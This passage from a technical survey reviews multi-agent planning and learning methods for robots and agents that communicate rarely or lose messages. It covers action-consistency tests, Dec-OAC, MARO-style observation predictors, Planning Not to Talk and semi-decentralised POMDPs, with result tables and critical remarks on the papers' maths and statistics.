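| 8 | EnforceAC | 0 | 248 | 36.4 s |

EnforceAC removed about 40% of the messages with no inconsistent choices, but took roughly ten times as long to compute. In a later version, with ten runs per setting, it removed 40% to 60%. The relaxed algorithm usually removed 5% to 20% of the remaining messages, and the robots chose different joint actions in at most 1.5% of steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, they sent between 167 and 175 of the 400 possible messages in three of the settings. But the computing time rose, because robots that go longer without communicating have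 more possible histories to check. A variant that examines only as many observations as it needs to identify the leading action reduced this time by 28% to 63%.

The second experiment used data from real wheeled robots that had to map a building from camera images while estimating their own positions. The possible images are too numerous to list, so each robot drew random samples of what its teammate might have seen. Kundu and colleagues averaged 30 runs, with higher objective values meaning mainly that a robot was more certain of both robots' final positions:

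| Method | Rounds of communication | Visual measurements sent | Planning sessions with different choices | Objective, robot 1 | Objective, robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 24.0 | 448 | 0% | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Relaxed test, ε = 0.2 | 15.5 | 367 | 23.6% | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Relaxed test, ε = 0.75 | 14.3 | 349 | 25.1% | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Relaxed test, ε = 0.9 | 13.8 | 342 | 31.0% | 8.9 | 7.7 |
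| Share nothing | 0 | 0 | 38.2% | 5.6 | 6.1 |

Exact calculations would have ruled out silent disagreement at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, yet the robots disagreed in almost a quarter of the sessions, probably because of sampling. In an example from Kundu and colleagues, a robot uses only ten samples, and two robots with different samples can get different totals for the same action. When that happens, the proof that both robots apply the same test no longer holds.

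At this setting, the robots still sent 82% of the measurements that full sharing would have required, but achieved only 54% and 34% of its improvement in the objective over sharing nothing.

### Agreeing on the wrong action

Action consistency alone is easy to achieve, since the agents could always perform a joint action fixed in advance. Kundu and colleagues point out that their certified action is better because it is optimal for each agent's local belief. It may still be a poor choice given what the agents know together. In the tiger problem, if both agents hear the tiger on the left when they first listen, VerifyAC certifies that they will listen again, while a centralised team would open the right door.

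*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) therefore defines a stronger condition, optimal action consistency, which requires all agents to select the joint action that is best given everything the team has observed. The paper illustrates the difference with two agents looking for fires. Each has just observed that its own cell is probably empty and is unsure about its teammate's cell, so both conclude that they should swap places. If they pooled their observations, they would know that both cells are probably empty and would go to a third cell that neither has seen.

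In the smaller experiment, two agents on a 2×2 grid aim to be as certain as possible about where the fires are. Both are in the top left cell and can go right or down. Each has observed that the cell on the right is "empty" but has not shared this observation. An observation is correct with probability 0.75.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman don't give the starting probabilities, but the choices they describe follow if fire has a probability of 0.2 in the right cell and 0.95 in the lower one. The table below uses these values. Its last three columns show the expected reduction in entropy, in bits, from the agents' next two observations.

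| Observations of the right cell | Probability of fire there | Both go right | One goes each way | Both go down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "empty" | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.072 |
| Two "empty" | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| One "empty", one "fire" | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.160 | 0.072 |

An agent that has seen only its own "empty" prefers that both go right. An agent that has seen "fire" would prefer this too, because it is even less certain about the right-hand cell. VerifyAC therefore certifies the choice without any message or risk of disagreement. But with both "empty" observations, the agents would be more certain about the right-hand cell than the lower one, and would learn nearly twice as much by going down.

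### Choosing the action most likely to be optimal

To find the better action, each agent can consider candidate joint beliefs instead of relying on its local belief. Let $h^1$ be what agent 1 knows, $d$ a possible set of agent 2's unshared observations, and $\mathbf{a}^*(h^1,d)$ the best joint action given both. The probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is the centralised optimum is

$$\Pr(\mathbf{A}^*=\mathbf{a}\mid h^1)=\sum_d \Pr(d\mid h^1)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{a}^*(h^1,d)=\mathbf{a}],$$

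where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The agent selects the action with the highest probability if this exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, and communicates if it does not. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman call the full planner Dec-OAC-POMDP-OL, here shortened to Dec-OAC.

In the fire example, when agent 1 sees "empty", the probability that agent 2 also saw "empty" rises to 0.71. The best action is to go down if both saw "empty" and to go right otherwise. Since 0.71 exceeds the threshold of 0.7 given by $\varepsilon = 0.3$, agent 1 chooses for both to go down.

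Agent 1 must then predict whether agent 2 will choose the same. For each $d$, it reconstructs what agent 2 would know, lists the observations that agent 2 would consider possible for agent 1, and applies the selection rule from agent 2's side. If $c$ is the common information and $\phi(c,d)$ the action agent 2 would select, the probability of agreement is

$$\Pr(\mathbf{A}^{(2)}=\mathbf{a}\mid h^1)=\sum_d \Pr(d\mid h^1)\,\mathbf{1}[\phi(c,d)=\mathbf{a}].$$

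If agent 2 saw "empty", its calculation mirrors agent 1's and it also chooses down. If it saw "fire", going right is best whatever agent 1 saw, so it chooses right. Agent 1 therefore assigns a probability of 0.71 to both agents choosing the same action.

If agent 2 saw "fire", it is certain which action is best, but it can calculate only a 0.46 probability that agent 1 will choose the same one. The formal selection rule applies the threshold only to the probability that an action is optimal, so agent 2 would stay silent and the agents would split up. If agent 2 also applied the threshold to the probability of agreement, as an illustration in the paper suggests, it would communicate.

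### When the combined guarantee is correct

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to obtain the probability of optimal action consistency. In the fire example, this gives $0.71 \times 0.71 \approx 0.51$. But going down is optimal exactly when agent 2 saw "empty", which is also exactly when agent 2 chooses down, so both conditions hold together with probability 0.71.

The product is correct only if the two events are statistically independent given what agent 1 knows. They always are when either probability is 0 or 1, so the guarantee is sound when both are 1. Otherwise there is no general reason to expect independence, because both events depend on agent 2's unshared observations. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman write that the guarantees "are independent, and can be satisfied separately in different combinations", but guarantees that can be satisfied separately are not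 necessarily statistically independent.

If two conditions have probabilities $p$ and $q$, the probability that both hold can lie anywhere between $\max(0,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$. With $p=q=0.7$, the range is 0.4 to 0.7, so the product, 0.49, can be too high or too low. Suppose agent 2's observations have ten equally likely values, an action is optimal for values 1 to 7, and agent 2 selects it for values 4 to 10. Both conditions hold only for values 4 to 7, so their joint probability is 0.4. The possible error shrinks as both probabilities approach 1. At 0.95 each, the true value lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and the product is 0.9025.

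An exact calculation would need almost no extra work. For each $d$, agent 1 has already determined which action is optimal and which one agent 2 would select, so it can add up the cases in which both are $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\sum_d \Pr(d\mid h^1)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{a}^*(h^1,d)=\mathbf{a}]\;\mathbf{1}[\phi(c,d)=\mathbf{a}].$$

Even an exact guarantee would not measure how much the team loses when the chosen action is wrong. In the fire example, the joint action most likely to be optimal is for both agents to go down, which yields 0.072 bits whatever agent 2 saw. Both going right yields 0.041 bits in the likely case and 0.224 in the other, for an average of 0.093. If agent 1 chose for the whole team, Roth's Q-POMDP rule, which averages values over the candidate beliefs, would select both going right.

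The actual outcome of Dec-OAC is slightly better than either, because agent 2 goes right if it saw "fire". The average gain with this split is 0.097 bits. The mismatch helps here because agent 2 can act on what it saw, and going separate ways does no harm.

The same behaviour does badly in the tiger problem. With one step left and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an agent that has heard the tiger once, on the left, believes with probability 0.58 that opening the right door is the centralised optimum, and with the same probability that its teammate will agree. It therefore opens that door without communicating. Its teammate opens the left door if it heard the tiger on the right, so the agents open different doors 42% of the time. Their expected reward is about −36.7, compared with −2 for listening. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ they would communicate, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

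### Whether to share data after agreeing

Once the agents have agreed on an action, they may still benefit from sharing their observations. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman add a separate test for this. For each $d$, the agent compares the action's value at the candidate joint belief $b_d$ with its value at the agent's local belief $b^1$. It asks for data if the expected difference is large relative to the value itself:

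$$\frac{\sum_d \Pr(d\mid h^1)\,\big|J(b_d,\mathbf{a})-J(b^1,\mathbf{a})\big|}{|J(b^1,\mathbf{a})|}>\delta.$$

Here, $J$ is the expected reward for the part of the plan that the agents carry out before replanning. The published definition has the inequality the other way round, but in the experiments the agents communicate when the ratio exceeds $\delta$. The denominator must also be an absolute value, since negative entropy gives negative rewards.

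This test makes most sense when the reward depends on what an agent knows. An agent looking for fires becomes more certain when it receives its teammate's observations, even if they don't change how it moves. In a task such as pushing a box, data that don't change any action would not move the box any further. The ratio may still be large in such a task, because new information can change the agent's estimate of how well the plan will go.

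### Results on the two grids

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman report two kinds of return. An agent's own return measures its certainty at the end from the data available to it. The centralised return measures the certainty of someone who has both agents' data, such as a control room that collects everything afterwards. Values closer to zero are better. These are the results for 25 runs on the 2×2 grid:

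| Method | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return | Centralised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data shared | −1.31 ± 0.16 | −1.31 ± 0.16 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |
| No communication | −1.53 ± 0.17 | −1.55 ± 0.18 | −1.37 ± 0.12 |
| R-VerifyAC, ε = 0.3 | −1.53 ± 0.17 | −1.55 ± 0.18 | −1.37 ± 0.12 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.15 | −1.55 ± 0.16 | −1.56 ± 0.17 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05 | −1.36 ± 0.16 | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |

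Dec-OAC matches the centralised return of a team that shares everything because it selects the same action. But without the later exchange of data, its agents end up slightly less certain than those that went right. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.05 triggers that exchange, so each agent knows more, while the centralised return stays the same.

In all of these runs, both agents had seen "empty", the case in which Dec-OAC guesses correctly. The table therefore shows the mechanism working but does not measure the method's average performance.

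The second experiment is a fairer test because the unshared observations varied. Two agents on a 4×4 grid with fires in the centre began with two unshared observations each and planned four times. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman ran it 75 times:

| Method | Inconsistent choices | Communication | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return | Centralised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data shared | 0% | 100% | −7.44 ± 0.40 | −7.44 ± 0.40 | −7.44 ± 0.40 |
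| No communication | 50% ± 25% | 0% | −7.95 ± 0.28 | −8.18 ± 0.34 | −7.57 ± 0.49 |
| R-VerifyAC, ε = 0.8 | 25% ± 25% | 12.5% ± 12.5% | −7.89 ± 0.31 | −7.93 ± 0.57 | −7.55 ± 0.46 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.1 | 25% ± 25% | 12.5% ± 12.5% | −7.89 ± 0.33 | −8.08 ± 0.36 | −7.45 ± 0.42 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.05 | 25% ± 25% | 62.5% ± 12.5% | −7.76 ± 0.39 | −7.81 ± 0.40 | −7.42 ± 0.39 |

With 12.5% of the communication, both methods cut the share of inconsistent choices from 50% to 25%. Dec-OAC had a centralised return of −7.45, almost the same as the −7.44 for full sharing, while R-VerifyAC had −7.55. The theory predicts this ordering, but the evidence for it is weak because even the gap between full sharing and no communication is only 0.13, and the reported intervals overlap widely.

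Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman do not define the intervals. If they are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the difference of 0.10 between the two methods is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the difference of 0.06 on the smaller grid is about 1.5. Comparing the methods run by run on the same random seeds might give a clearer answer, but the tables contain only totals for each method.

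The setting $\varepsilon = 0.8$ also makes the guarantee very weak, since an action needs only a probability above 0.2 of being optimal. That may explain why a quarter of the choices were still inconsistent. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.05 increased communication fivefold and improved each agent's returns, but it did not reduce the reported share of inconsistent choices.

### Growing histories and fixed plans

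Both methods need much more computation when the agents go many steps without communicating. If each agent can receive five different observations at each step and neither shares anything for five steps, each has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible histories. VerifyAC checks the two agents' histories separately, for a total of 6,250 beliefs. Dec-OAC has to combine every history of one agent with every history of the other to predict the teammate's choice, which gives about 9.8 million joint histories.

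For each joint history, the planner compares all sequences of joint actions up to its horizon, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. If rewards depend only on states and actions, the agents can compute the value of each sequence from each state once and reuse it for every belief. This shortcut does not apply to the fire-detection experiments, where the reward depends on the belief.

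The planners also compare fixed sequences of actions, so agents can respond to new observations only when they plan again. "Optimal" in Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's guarantee therefore means the best fixed sequence given all the data, and a full centralised joint policy may do better. In the tiger problem, listening has no value in a fixed sequence because later actions cannot depend on what the agents hear. At a belief of 0.7, such a planner would open a door, for an expected reward of −1 instead of −2 for listening, whereas Roth's policy would listen again. The search and fire problems avoid this difficulty by using negative entropy, which rewards information directly.

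Kundu and colleagues note that their idea extends beyond fixed sequences. Agents with a precomputed centralised joint policy could look up the action for each belief instead of planning again, although they would still have to list the possible histories.

Both papers prove their guarantees only for two agents. In a larger team, an agent would have to consider every combination of its teammates' unshared observations. Messages that reach only some of the agents would also give different pairs of agents different common information.

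## Policies that predict observations when messages are lost

MCAS, which infers a joint belief from suggested actions, needs a message from every teammate at every step. The planners that check for action consistency rely on data arriving whenever the agents decide to share it. But real radio links drop messages at random, sometimes for long periods. Each agent can still use a policy that takes every agent's observations as input if it replaces the missing ones with predictions.

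### A matrix of message probabilities

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model unreliable links with a hybrid POMDP. This is a Dec-POMDP with an added matrix $C$, whose entry $p_{i,j}$ is the probability that agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s observation at a given step. For two agents, an example is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

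Agent 1 receives 80% of agent 2's observations, agent 2 receives 30% of agent 1's, and each always has its own. The agents never receive each other's observations if $C$ is the identity matrix, and always do if every entry is 1.

A hybrid POMDP with a known matrix is equivalent to a Dec-POMDP in which an agent's observations include whatever messages reach it, so a planner could in principle solve it directly. Santos and colleagues instead assume that the agents don't know the matrix, which is drawn from an unknown distribution $\mu$. A good policy $\pi$ therefore has a high average value $\mathbb{E}_{C\sim\mu}[J(\pi;C)]$, where $J(\pi;C)$ is its expected discounted reward under matrix $C$.

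### Filling in the missing observations

Their method, MARO (Multi-Agent Observation Sharing under Communication Dropout), trains two things at once by trial and error in simulation. Each agent learns a policy that takes the joint observation as input. A single predictor learns how the joint observation changes from one step to the next. It is an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory $h_t$ forward in time, and its training minimises

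$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(\Delta_t^i \mid \mathbf{o}_t,h_t), \qquad \Delta_t^i = o_{t+1}^i - o_t^i.$$

The loss is high when the predictor gave a low probability to the change that occurred. All observations are available during training, so neither the policy nor the predictor has to handle missing ones.

At run time each agent has its own copy of the predictor. At every step it

1. predicts the new joint observation from its previous one, which may itself contain predictions,
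2. replaces the predicted entries with its own observation and any that arrived,
3. applies its policy to the completed joint observation and acts.

Santos and colleagues tested MARO in six tasks with four learning algorithms. The next table gives the results for one of the algorithms, MAPPO, where higher scores are better. Each run used a message probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In HearSee, one agent knows where a landmark is, the other knows where both agents are, and they have to reach the landmark. In the two SpreadXY tasks, some agents see only horizontal positions and others only vertical ones.

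| Task | Agents trained on their own observations | Zeros in place of missing observations | Random gaps in training, with missing entries marked | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerListener | −59.6 | −39.3 | −27.5 | −25.2 |
| HearSee | −70.5 | −82.2 | −30.9 | −31.4 |
| SpreadXY, two agents | −212.6 | −221.5 | −163.5 | −161.2 |
| SpreadXY, four agents | −1,116.9 | −1,196.5 | −1,149.7 | −827.4 |
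| SpreadBlindfold | −420.3 | −403.3 | −412.5 | −399.9 |
| Foraging | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The column with zeros is the best test of the predictor, because those policies also trained with complete observations. MARO outperformed them in all six tasks. Across all algorithms, it matched or beat every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations. The clear exceptions were in foraging, where MARO scored 0.35 and 0.44 with two other algorithms, while policies trained with random gaps scored 0.53 and 0.59.

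Santos and colleagues suggest that MARO's policies struggle when few messages arrive because they never had to rely on predictions during training. When the researchers replaced random observations with predictions during training, the two foraging scores rose to 0.52 and 0.60. This change did not help in every task and sometimes lowered the score.

The tasks suit prediction because positions change smoothly and the agents always share their observations at the first step. The landmark in HearSee doesn't move, so the agent that needs its position only has to remember the first message. Santos and colleagues left out several standard tasks because sharing observations brought no advantage on them, even with perfect links.

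Prediction is riskier when the missing observation is a noisy signal about a hidden state. Suppose each agent in Roth's tiger problem filled in the sound its teammate most probably heard. It would always assume its teammate had heard the same side and open a door after one listen, so the agents would often open different doors, as with Dec-OAC at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A policy that receives one completed observation cannot account for how uncertain the missing part was. An MCAS coordinator loses similar information when it picks a single candidate belief.

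### Weighting the predictor's errors

In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (July 2026), Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues argue that MARO's predictor wastes capacity because it is trained to predict every transition equally well. While agents are learning, they try random actions and follow early policies that they later abandon, so the predictor learns to predict movements that the trained team will rarely make.

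Their version, Value-Aware MARO, gives more weight to transitions in which the agents' actions turned out well. The learning algorithm already measures this. Its critic, a second neural network, estimates the future reward $V(\mathbf{o})$ from each joint observation. The difference

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{o}_{t+1}) - V(\mathbf{o}_t)$$

is positive if a step went better than the critic expected. The advantage $\hat A_t$ adds up this difference and later ones, with decreasing weights. The predictor then minimises the average of

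$$w_t\,\big[-\log p_\phi(\Delta\mathbf{o}_t \mid \mathbf{o}_t)\big], \qquad w_t = \frac{\max(0,\,1+\lambda\hat A_t)}{\text{average of } \max(0,\,1+\lambda\hat A)},$$

where the average runs over the training batch and $\lambda$ is 1 in all the experiments. For example, four transitions with advantages of 1, 0, −0.5 and −2 receive weights of about 2.29, 1.14, 0.57 and 0. The predictor learns nothing from the last one.

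Kafadar and colleagues derive the weights by asking how the predictor's expected loss will change when the policy next improves. A policy update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, in proportion to $\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o})$. To a first approximation, this multiplies a transition's contribution to the loss by

$$1+\alpha\hat A\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o})\rVert^2,$$

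where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. They then replace $\alpha$ and the squared gradient with the single constant $\lambda$. This is a convenient shortcut, since the gradient differs from one transition to the next.

Despite the method's name, these weights don't measure how much a prediction error would reduce the team's reward. A teammate's excellent move on the far side of the map gets a high weight even if it doesn't affect what the other agents should do. A near-collision after a bad move may get no weight, even though a good prediction could help an agent avoid the next one. A direct measure would compare the value of the action chosen from the real observation with that of the action chosen from the predicted one.

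Kafadar and colleagues compared their method with ordinary MARO in five of the earlier tasks, using MAPPO and policies trained with complete observations:

| Task | Predictor | No messages | 20% of messages arrive | All messages arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | MARO | −102.6 ± 26.9 | −35.9 ± 4.4 | −24.4 ± 0.7 |
| | Value-Aware | −37.5 ± 2.9 | −26.3 ± 1.2 | −24.3 ± 1.2 |
| SpreadXY, four agents | MARO | −1,264.4 ± 19.9 | −981.7 ± 17.6 | −834.4 ± 11.4 |
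| | Value-Aware | −1,133.6 ± 9.3 | −937.0 ± 15.8 | −834.4 ± 11.4 |
| SpreadXY, two agents | MARO | −213.8 ± 20.6 | −171.4 ± 6.5 | −153.8 ± 0.7 |
| | Value-Aware | −188.9 ± 2.6 | −163.5 ± 1.6 | −153.8 ± 0.7 |
| SpreadBlindfold | MARO | −422.0 ± 3.9 | −421.5 ± 5.1 | −423.4 ± 2.5 |
| | Value-Aware | −424.6 ± 2.9 | −423.5 ± 4.5 | −423.4 ± 4.3 |
| SpeakerListener | MARO | −27.0 ± 3.5 | −26.6 ± 1.1 | −27.2 ± 2.2 |
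| | Value-Aware | −27.4 ± 0.9 | −29.0 ± 0.2 | −27.2 ± 1.0 |

Without messages, the new weights recovered 83% of MARO's loss in HearSee, 42% in the two-agent SpreadXY task and 30% in the four-agent one. Kafadar and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 20%, which matches the average over these three tasks at the two lower message rates. Most of that average comes from HearSee, where scores improved by 63% and 27%, compared with 5% to 12% in the SpreadXY tasks. They also report a 64.7% fall in variance, but this is the average fall in the standard deviation.

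The other two tasks show no benefit because MARO performs just as well there when messages stop. In SpeakerListener, one agent has to go to a target that only the other can identify. If it never learned the target, it could hardly do as well as an agent that always receives messages, so the "no messages" runs probably begin with a shared observation, as in the original MARO experiments.

The two methods may also differ in more than the weights. Value-Aware MARO trains its predictor on the same batches of 10 as the policy, whereas ordinary MARO uses batches of 32, apparently drawn from a store of older transitions. Fresher data alone could stop the predictor from learning behaviour that the policy has abandoned. Running the new version with $\lambda = 0$ would separate the two effects.

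Kafadar and colleagues also did not compare Value-Aware MARO with agents trained to act without messages. In the four-agent SpreadXY task, such agents scored −1,116.9 in experiments by Santos and colleagues, slightly better than Value-Aware MARO's −1,133.6 without messages. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but it suggests that predictions help little in this task when all messages are lost. Kafadar and colleagues tested at most four agents and did not test bursts of message loss.

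Herald is a newer predictor designed for long gaps between messages. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds it to a team that has already learned to exchange compressed summaries of what each agent has seen. When 90% of messages are lost independently, a run of losses lasts ten steps on average. Herald attaches a confidence estimate to each prediction, and it trains partly on runs in which the agents act on its earlier predictions, so it learns from the kind of errors it will meet in use. In simulated StarCraft battles, the team kept 92.1% of its ideal performance at this loss rate. How much the predictor contributed depends on how well the same team would do with no messages at all, since local observations were almost enough in the related SMACv2 benchmark.

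### Choosing a policy that needs few messages

A team can also prepare for lost messages by choosing a joint policy in which the agents depend little on one another. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, do this for teams in which each agent always sees its own local state. While communication works, the agents share their states and agree on a joint action. When it fails, each agent switches to what Karabag and colleagues call imaginary play:

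1. It simulates a new state for each teammate, using the teammate's last known or imagined state and action.
2. It combines these imagined states with its own real state.
3. It draws a joint action from the joint policy and performs its own part.

When communication returns, the real states replace the imagined ones.

The agents draw states and actions at random instead of choosing the most likely ones, which makes the result easy to analyse. An agent and its imaginary teammates behave like a real team with full communication, so the agent's own path has the same probabilities as it would with full communication. But each agent imagines a different team, so if the agents never communicate, the only change is that their paths become statistically independent.

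Karabag and colleagues measure this connection by the total correlation,

$$C_\pi = \sum_{i=1}^N H(X^i) - H(X),$$

where $X^i$ is agent $i$'s path of states and actions, $X$ is the joint path, and $H$ is entropy. If the agents' paths are independent, $C_\pi$ is zero. If $v^{\text{full}}$ is the team's probability of success with full communication, its probability under imaginary play is at least

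$$v^{\text{full}} - \sqrt{1-e^{-C_\pi}}.$$

This guarantee holds no matter when messages are lost, even if the losses depend on where the agents have gone. If communication instead fails independently at each step with probability $q$, then $qC_\pi$ replaces $C_\pi$, which makes the guarantee stronger.

Suppose two robots must pass through a narrow valley one after the other, and the joint policy chooses the order by a fair coin toss. Each robot's path contains one bit of uncertainty, and so does the joint path, so the total correlation is one bit, or 0.69 nats, the unit the formula uses. Without communication, each robot simulates its own coin toss. The results differ half the time, and the robots then enter the valley together. The probability of success falls from 1 to 0.5, which is still above the formula's lower bound of 0.29. If the policy always sends robot 1 first, the total correlation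 is zero and losing communication does not reduce the probability of success.

The guarantee is useful only when the agents are nearly independent. For example, to limit the possible loss to five percentage points, the total correlation must be at most about 0.0025.

To find a suitable policy, Karabag and colleagues maximise

$$v^{\text{full}} - \delta\,\ell^{\text{full}} - \beta\,\bar C_\pi,$$

where $\ell^{\text{full}}$ is the expected length of the path, $\bar C_\pi$ is an upper bound on the total correlation that is easier to compute, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ set the trade-off. Their method finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

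The first test had two robots on a 5×5 grid. Both can reach their targets quickly through the same valley if they take turns, or one can use a second valley beside dangerous water. A robot's move goes astray 5% of the time. An ordinary policy sends both robots through the shared valley and succeeds with probability 0.99 with communication and 0.82 without it. The new policy sends them through different valleys and succeeds with probability 0.97 with or without communication. In a second test, three robots had to cross a grid without colliding. Without communication, the new policy succeeded 70% of the time and the ordinary one 17%.

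(Karabag and colleagues give two figures for the reduction in total correlation in the two-robot test. The policy's value is one fifth of the ordinary policy's according to the abstract, but three orders of magnitude smaller according to the results section.)

The model is a special case of the Dec-POMDP. Each agent knows its own state exactly, so the pooled observations always identify the joint state. No agent's action affects how another agent moves, and the team's only aim is to reach certain joint states while avoiding others. The tiger problem doesn't fit this model, because both agents receive noisy information about the same tiger and either can reset the problem. Neither does box pushing, because the large box moves only if both agents push. In such problems, an agent's imaginary teammates would not reproduce how the real ones affect its path, so the argument behind the guarantee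 would fail.

### Planning for the communication pattern

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) includes the opportunities to communicate in the planning problem. Its semi-decentralised POMDP, or SDec-POMDP, is a Dec-POMDP with an added probability distribution over how long each agent must wait until it can next share information. Agents that can communicate pool their histories in a common memory and follow a central policy based on it. The others follow local policies based on what they know.

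In the SDec-POMDP, the waiting time can depend on the state and the agents' actions, whereas the message probabilities in the hybrid POMDP do not depend on what the agents do. A planner for the SDec-POMDP can therefore send two robots to a place where they can communicate, if the information is worth the detour.

The SDec-POMDP includes the Dec-POMDP as the special case with no communication and the MPOMDP as the special case with full communication. Al-Husseini and colleagues describe it as equivalent to both, but this cannot mean that a team can earn the same reward in each, because an MPOMDP policy may use observations that agents in an SDec-POMDP have had no chance to share. Finding an optimal policy for an SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP.

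Their exact algorithm, RS-SDA*, builds a policy piece by piece:

1. It starts with an empty policy and keeps a list of partly completed ones.
2. It takes the policy with the highest upper bound on its value and tries every action for one more history. This is a joint action for a shared history, or one agent's action for a local history.
3. After completing a time step, it merges histories that are equivalent for planning, such as shared histories that lead to the same joint belief.
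4. It computes new upper bounds by assuming easier conditions for the remaining steps. For the cases in which the agents communicate, for instance, it uses the value of a fully centralised team.
5. It stops when the policy with the highest bound is complete.

The bounds never underestimate what a policy can achieve, so no unfinished policy can turn out better than the one the algorithm returns.

Al-Husseini and colleagues compared the optimal values with those of teams that never communicate and teams that always do. The last column gives the semi-decentralised team's gain over the team that never communicates, as a share of the gain made by the team that always does.

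| Problem | Steps | When the agents can share histories | Decentralised | Semi-decentralised | Centralised | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 75% of the time when both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| Firefighting | 5 | When both work on the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box pushing | 5 | When both are in a designated area | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 | 100% |
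| Mars rover | 6 | On the right side of the grid | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.8% |
| Mars rover | 6 | Near the same unfinished sampling site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Mars rover | 6 | Near the same unfinished drilling site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.6% |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | When one vehicle has arrived and the other is one cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

In the rover results, the benefit of communication depends on where it happens. Sharing information near a drilling site, where the rovers have to work together, is almost as good as sharing it everywhere. Over six steps, sharing it near a sampling site gains nothing, but over four steps it closes about half the gap.

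In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must pick up a patient together and deliver the patient to a hospital. Al-Husseini and colleagues say that the semi-decentralised team recovers about 96% of the centralised value (6.36 out of 6.62). Over six steps, all three values are close to 3.2, about what a team earns for the pickup alone. Communication starts to matter at seven steps, probably because a well-coordinated team then has time to make the delivery.

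The tiger scores need a correction before anyone compares them with others. Al-Husseini and colleagues give a hearing accuracy of 0.75 in their appendix, but their reported centralised value of 60.51 fits 0.85. A team that shares everything and opens a door as soon as it has one more matching pair for one side than for the other would earn about 60.3 in ten steps at an accuracy of 0.85, but only about 34 at 0.75.

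Planning for limited communication can be faster than planning for none. The ten-step tiger problem took 271 seconds without communication and less than one second with it, probably because one joint belief can replace many separate histories whenever the agents share their histories. But the evacuation problem exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory at eight steps. Unlike MARO's agents, the planner must also be given the communication rules beforehand.

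Under the same communication rules, no centralised policy with a predictor can do better than the optimal semi-decentralised policy. Comparing such a policy with the values in the table could therefore show how much a team loses by adding a predictor to a centralised policy instead of planning for gaps in communication, but Al-Husseini and colleagues did not test this on these problems.

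## Bounds on the lost value

However agents run a centralised joint policy without messages, each one chooses its actions from its own history. Together they therefore follow some decentralised joint policy, whose value cannot exceed $V^*$, the value of the best one. Random choices don't help, even if the agents share their random numbers, because an average over several policies is never better than the best of them. If $V^{\text{P}}$ is the value with full sharing and $V^\pi$ is the value the agents achieve, their loss is

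$$V^{\text{P}}-V^\pi=(V^{\text{P}}-V^*)+(V^*-V^\pi).$$

Better execution can reduce $V^*-V^\pi$, but only communication can close the gap between $V^{\text{P}}$ and $V^*$. Measuring that gap exactly requires solving the Dec-POMDP, but upper bounds on $V^*$ are easier to compute.

### Three upper bounds

Oliehoek and colleagues compare three such bounds. Each is the value of a team that knows more than the real one:

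- Q-MDP assumes that the agents will see the state from the next step on.
- Q-POMDP, which Roth's agents use to choose actions, assumes that they share every observation at once. Its value at the starting belief is $V^{\text{P}}$.
- Q-BG assumes that each agent has its own latest observation immediately and receives its teammates' observations one step late. "BG" stands for Bayesian game, a decision in which each participant has private information.

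The bounds always have the same order:

$$Q^*\le Q_{\text{BG}}\le Q_{\text{POMDP}}\le Q_{\text{MDP}}.$$

The proof compares teams that share their observations after a delay of $k$ steps. A team with a shorter delay can ignore its newest information and act like a team with a longer one, so shortening the delay never lowers the best achievable value. Q-POMDP corresponds to no delay, Q-BG to a delay of one step, and a Dec-POMDP to a delay that lasts the whole run. Q-MDP's value is at least as high as Q-POMDP's because seeing the state is at least as good as seeing everyone's observations.

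A small example shows where Q-BG and Q-POMDP differ. Two agents each see x or y, all four combinations are equally likely, and each agent then has two possible actions. The table gives the value of the team's next joint action:

| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Agents share what they see | Agents use only what they see themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 2.0 | 2.0 |
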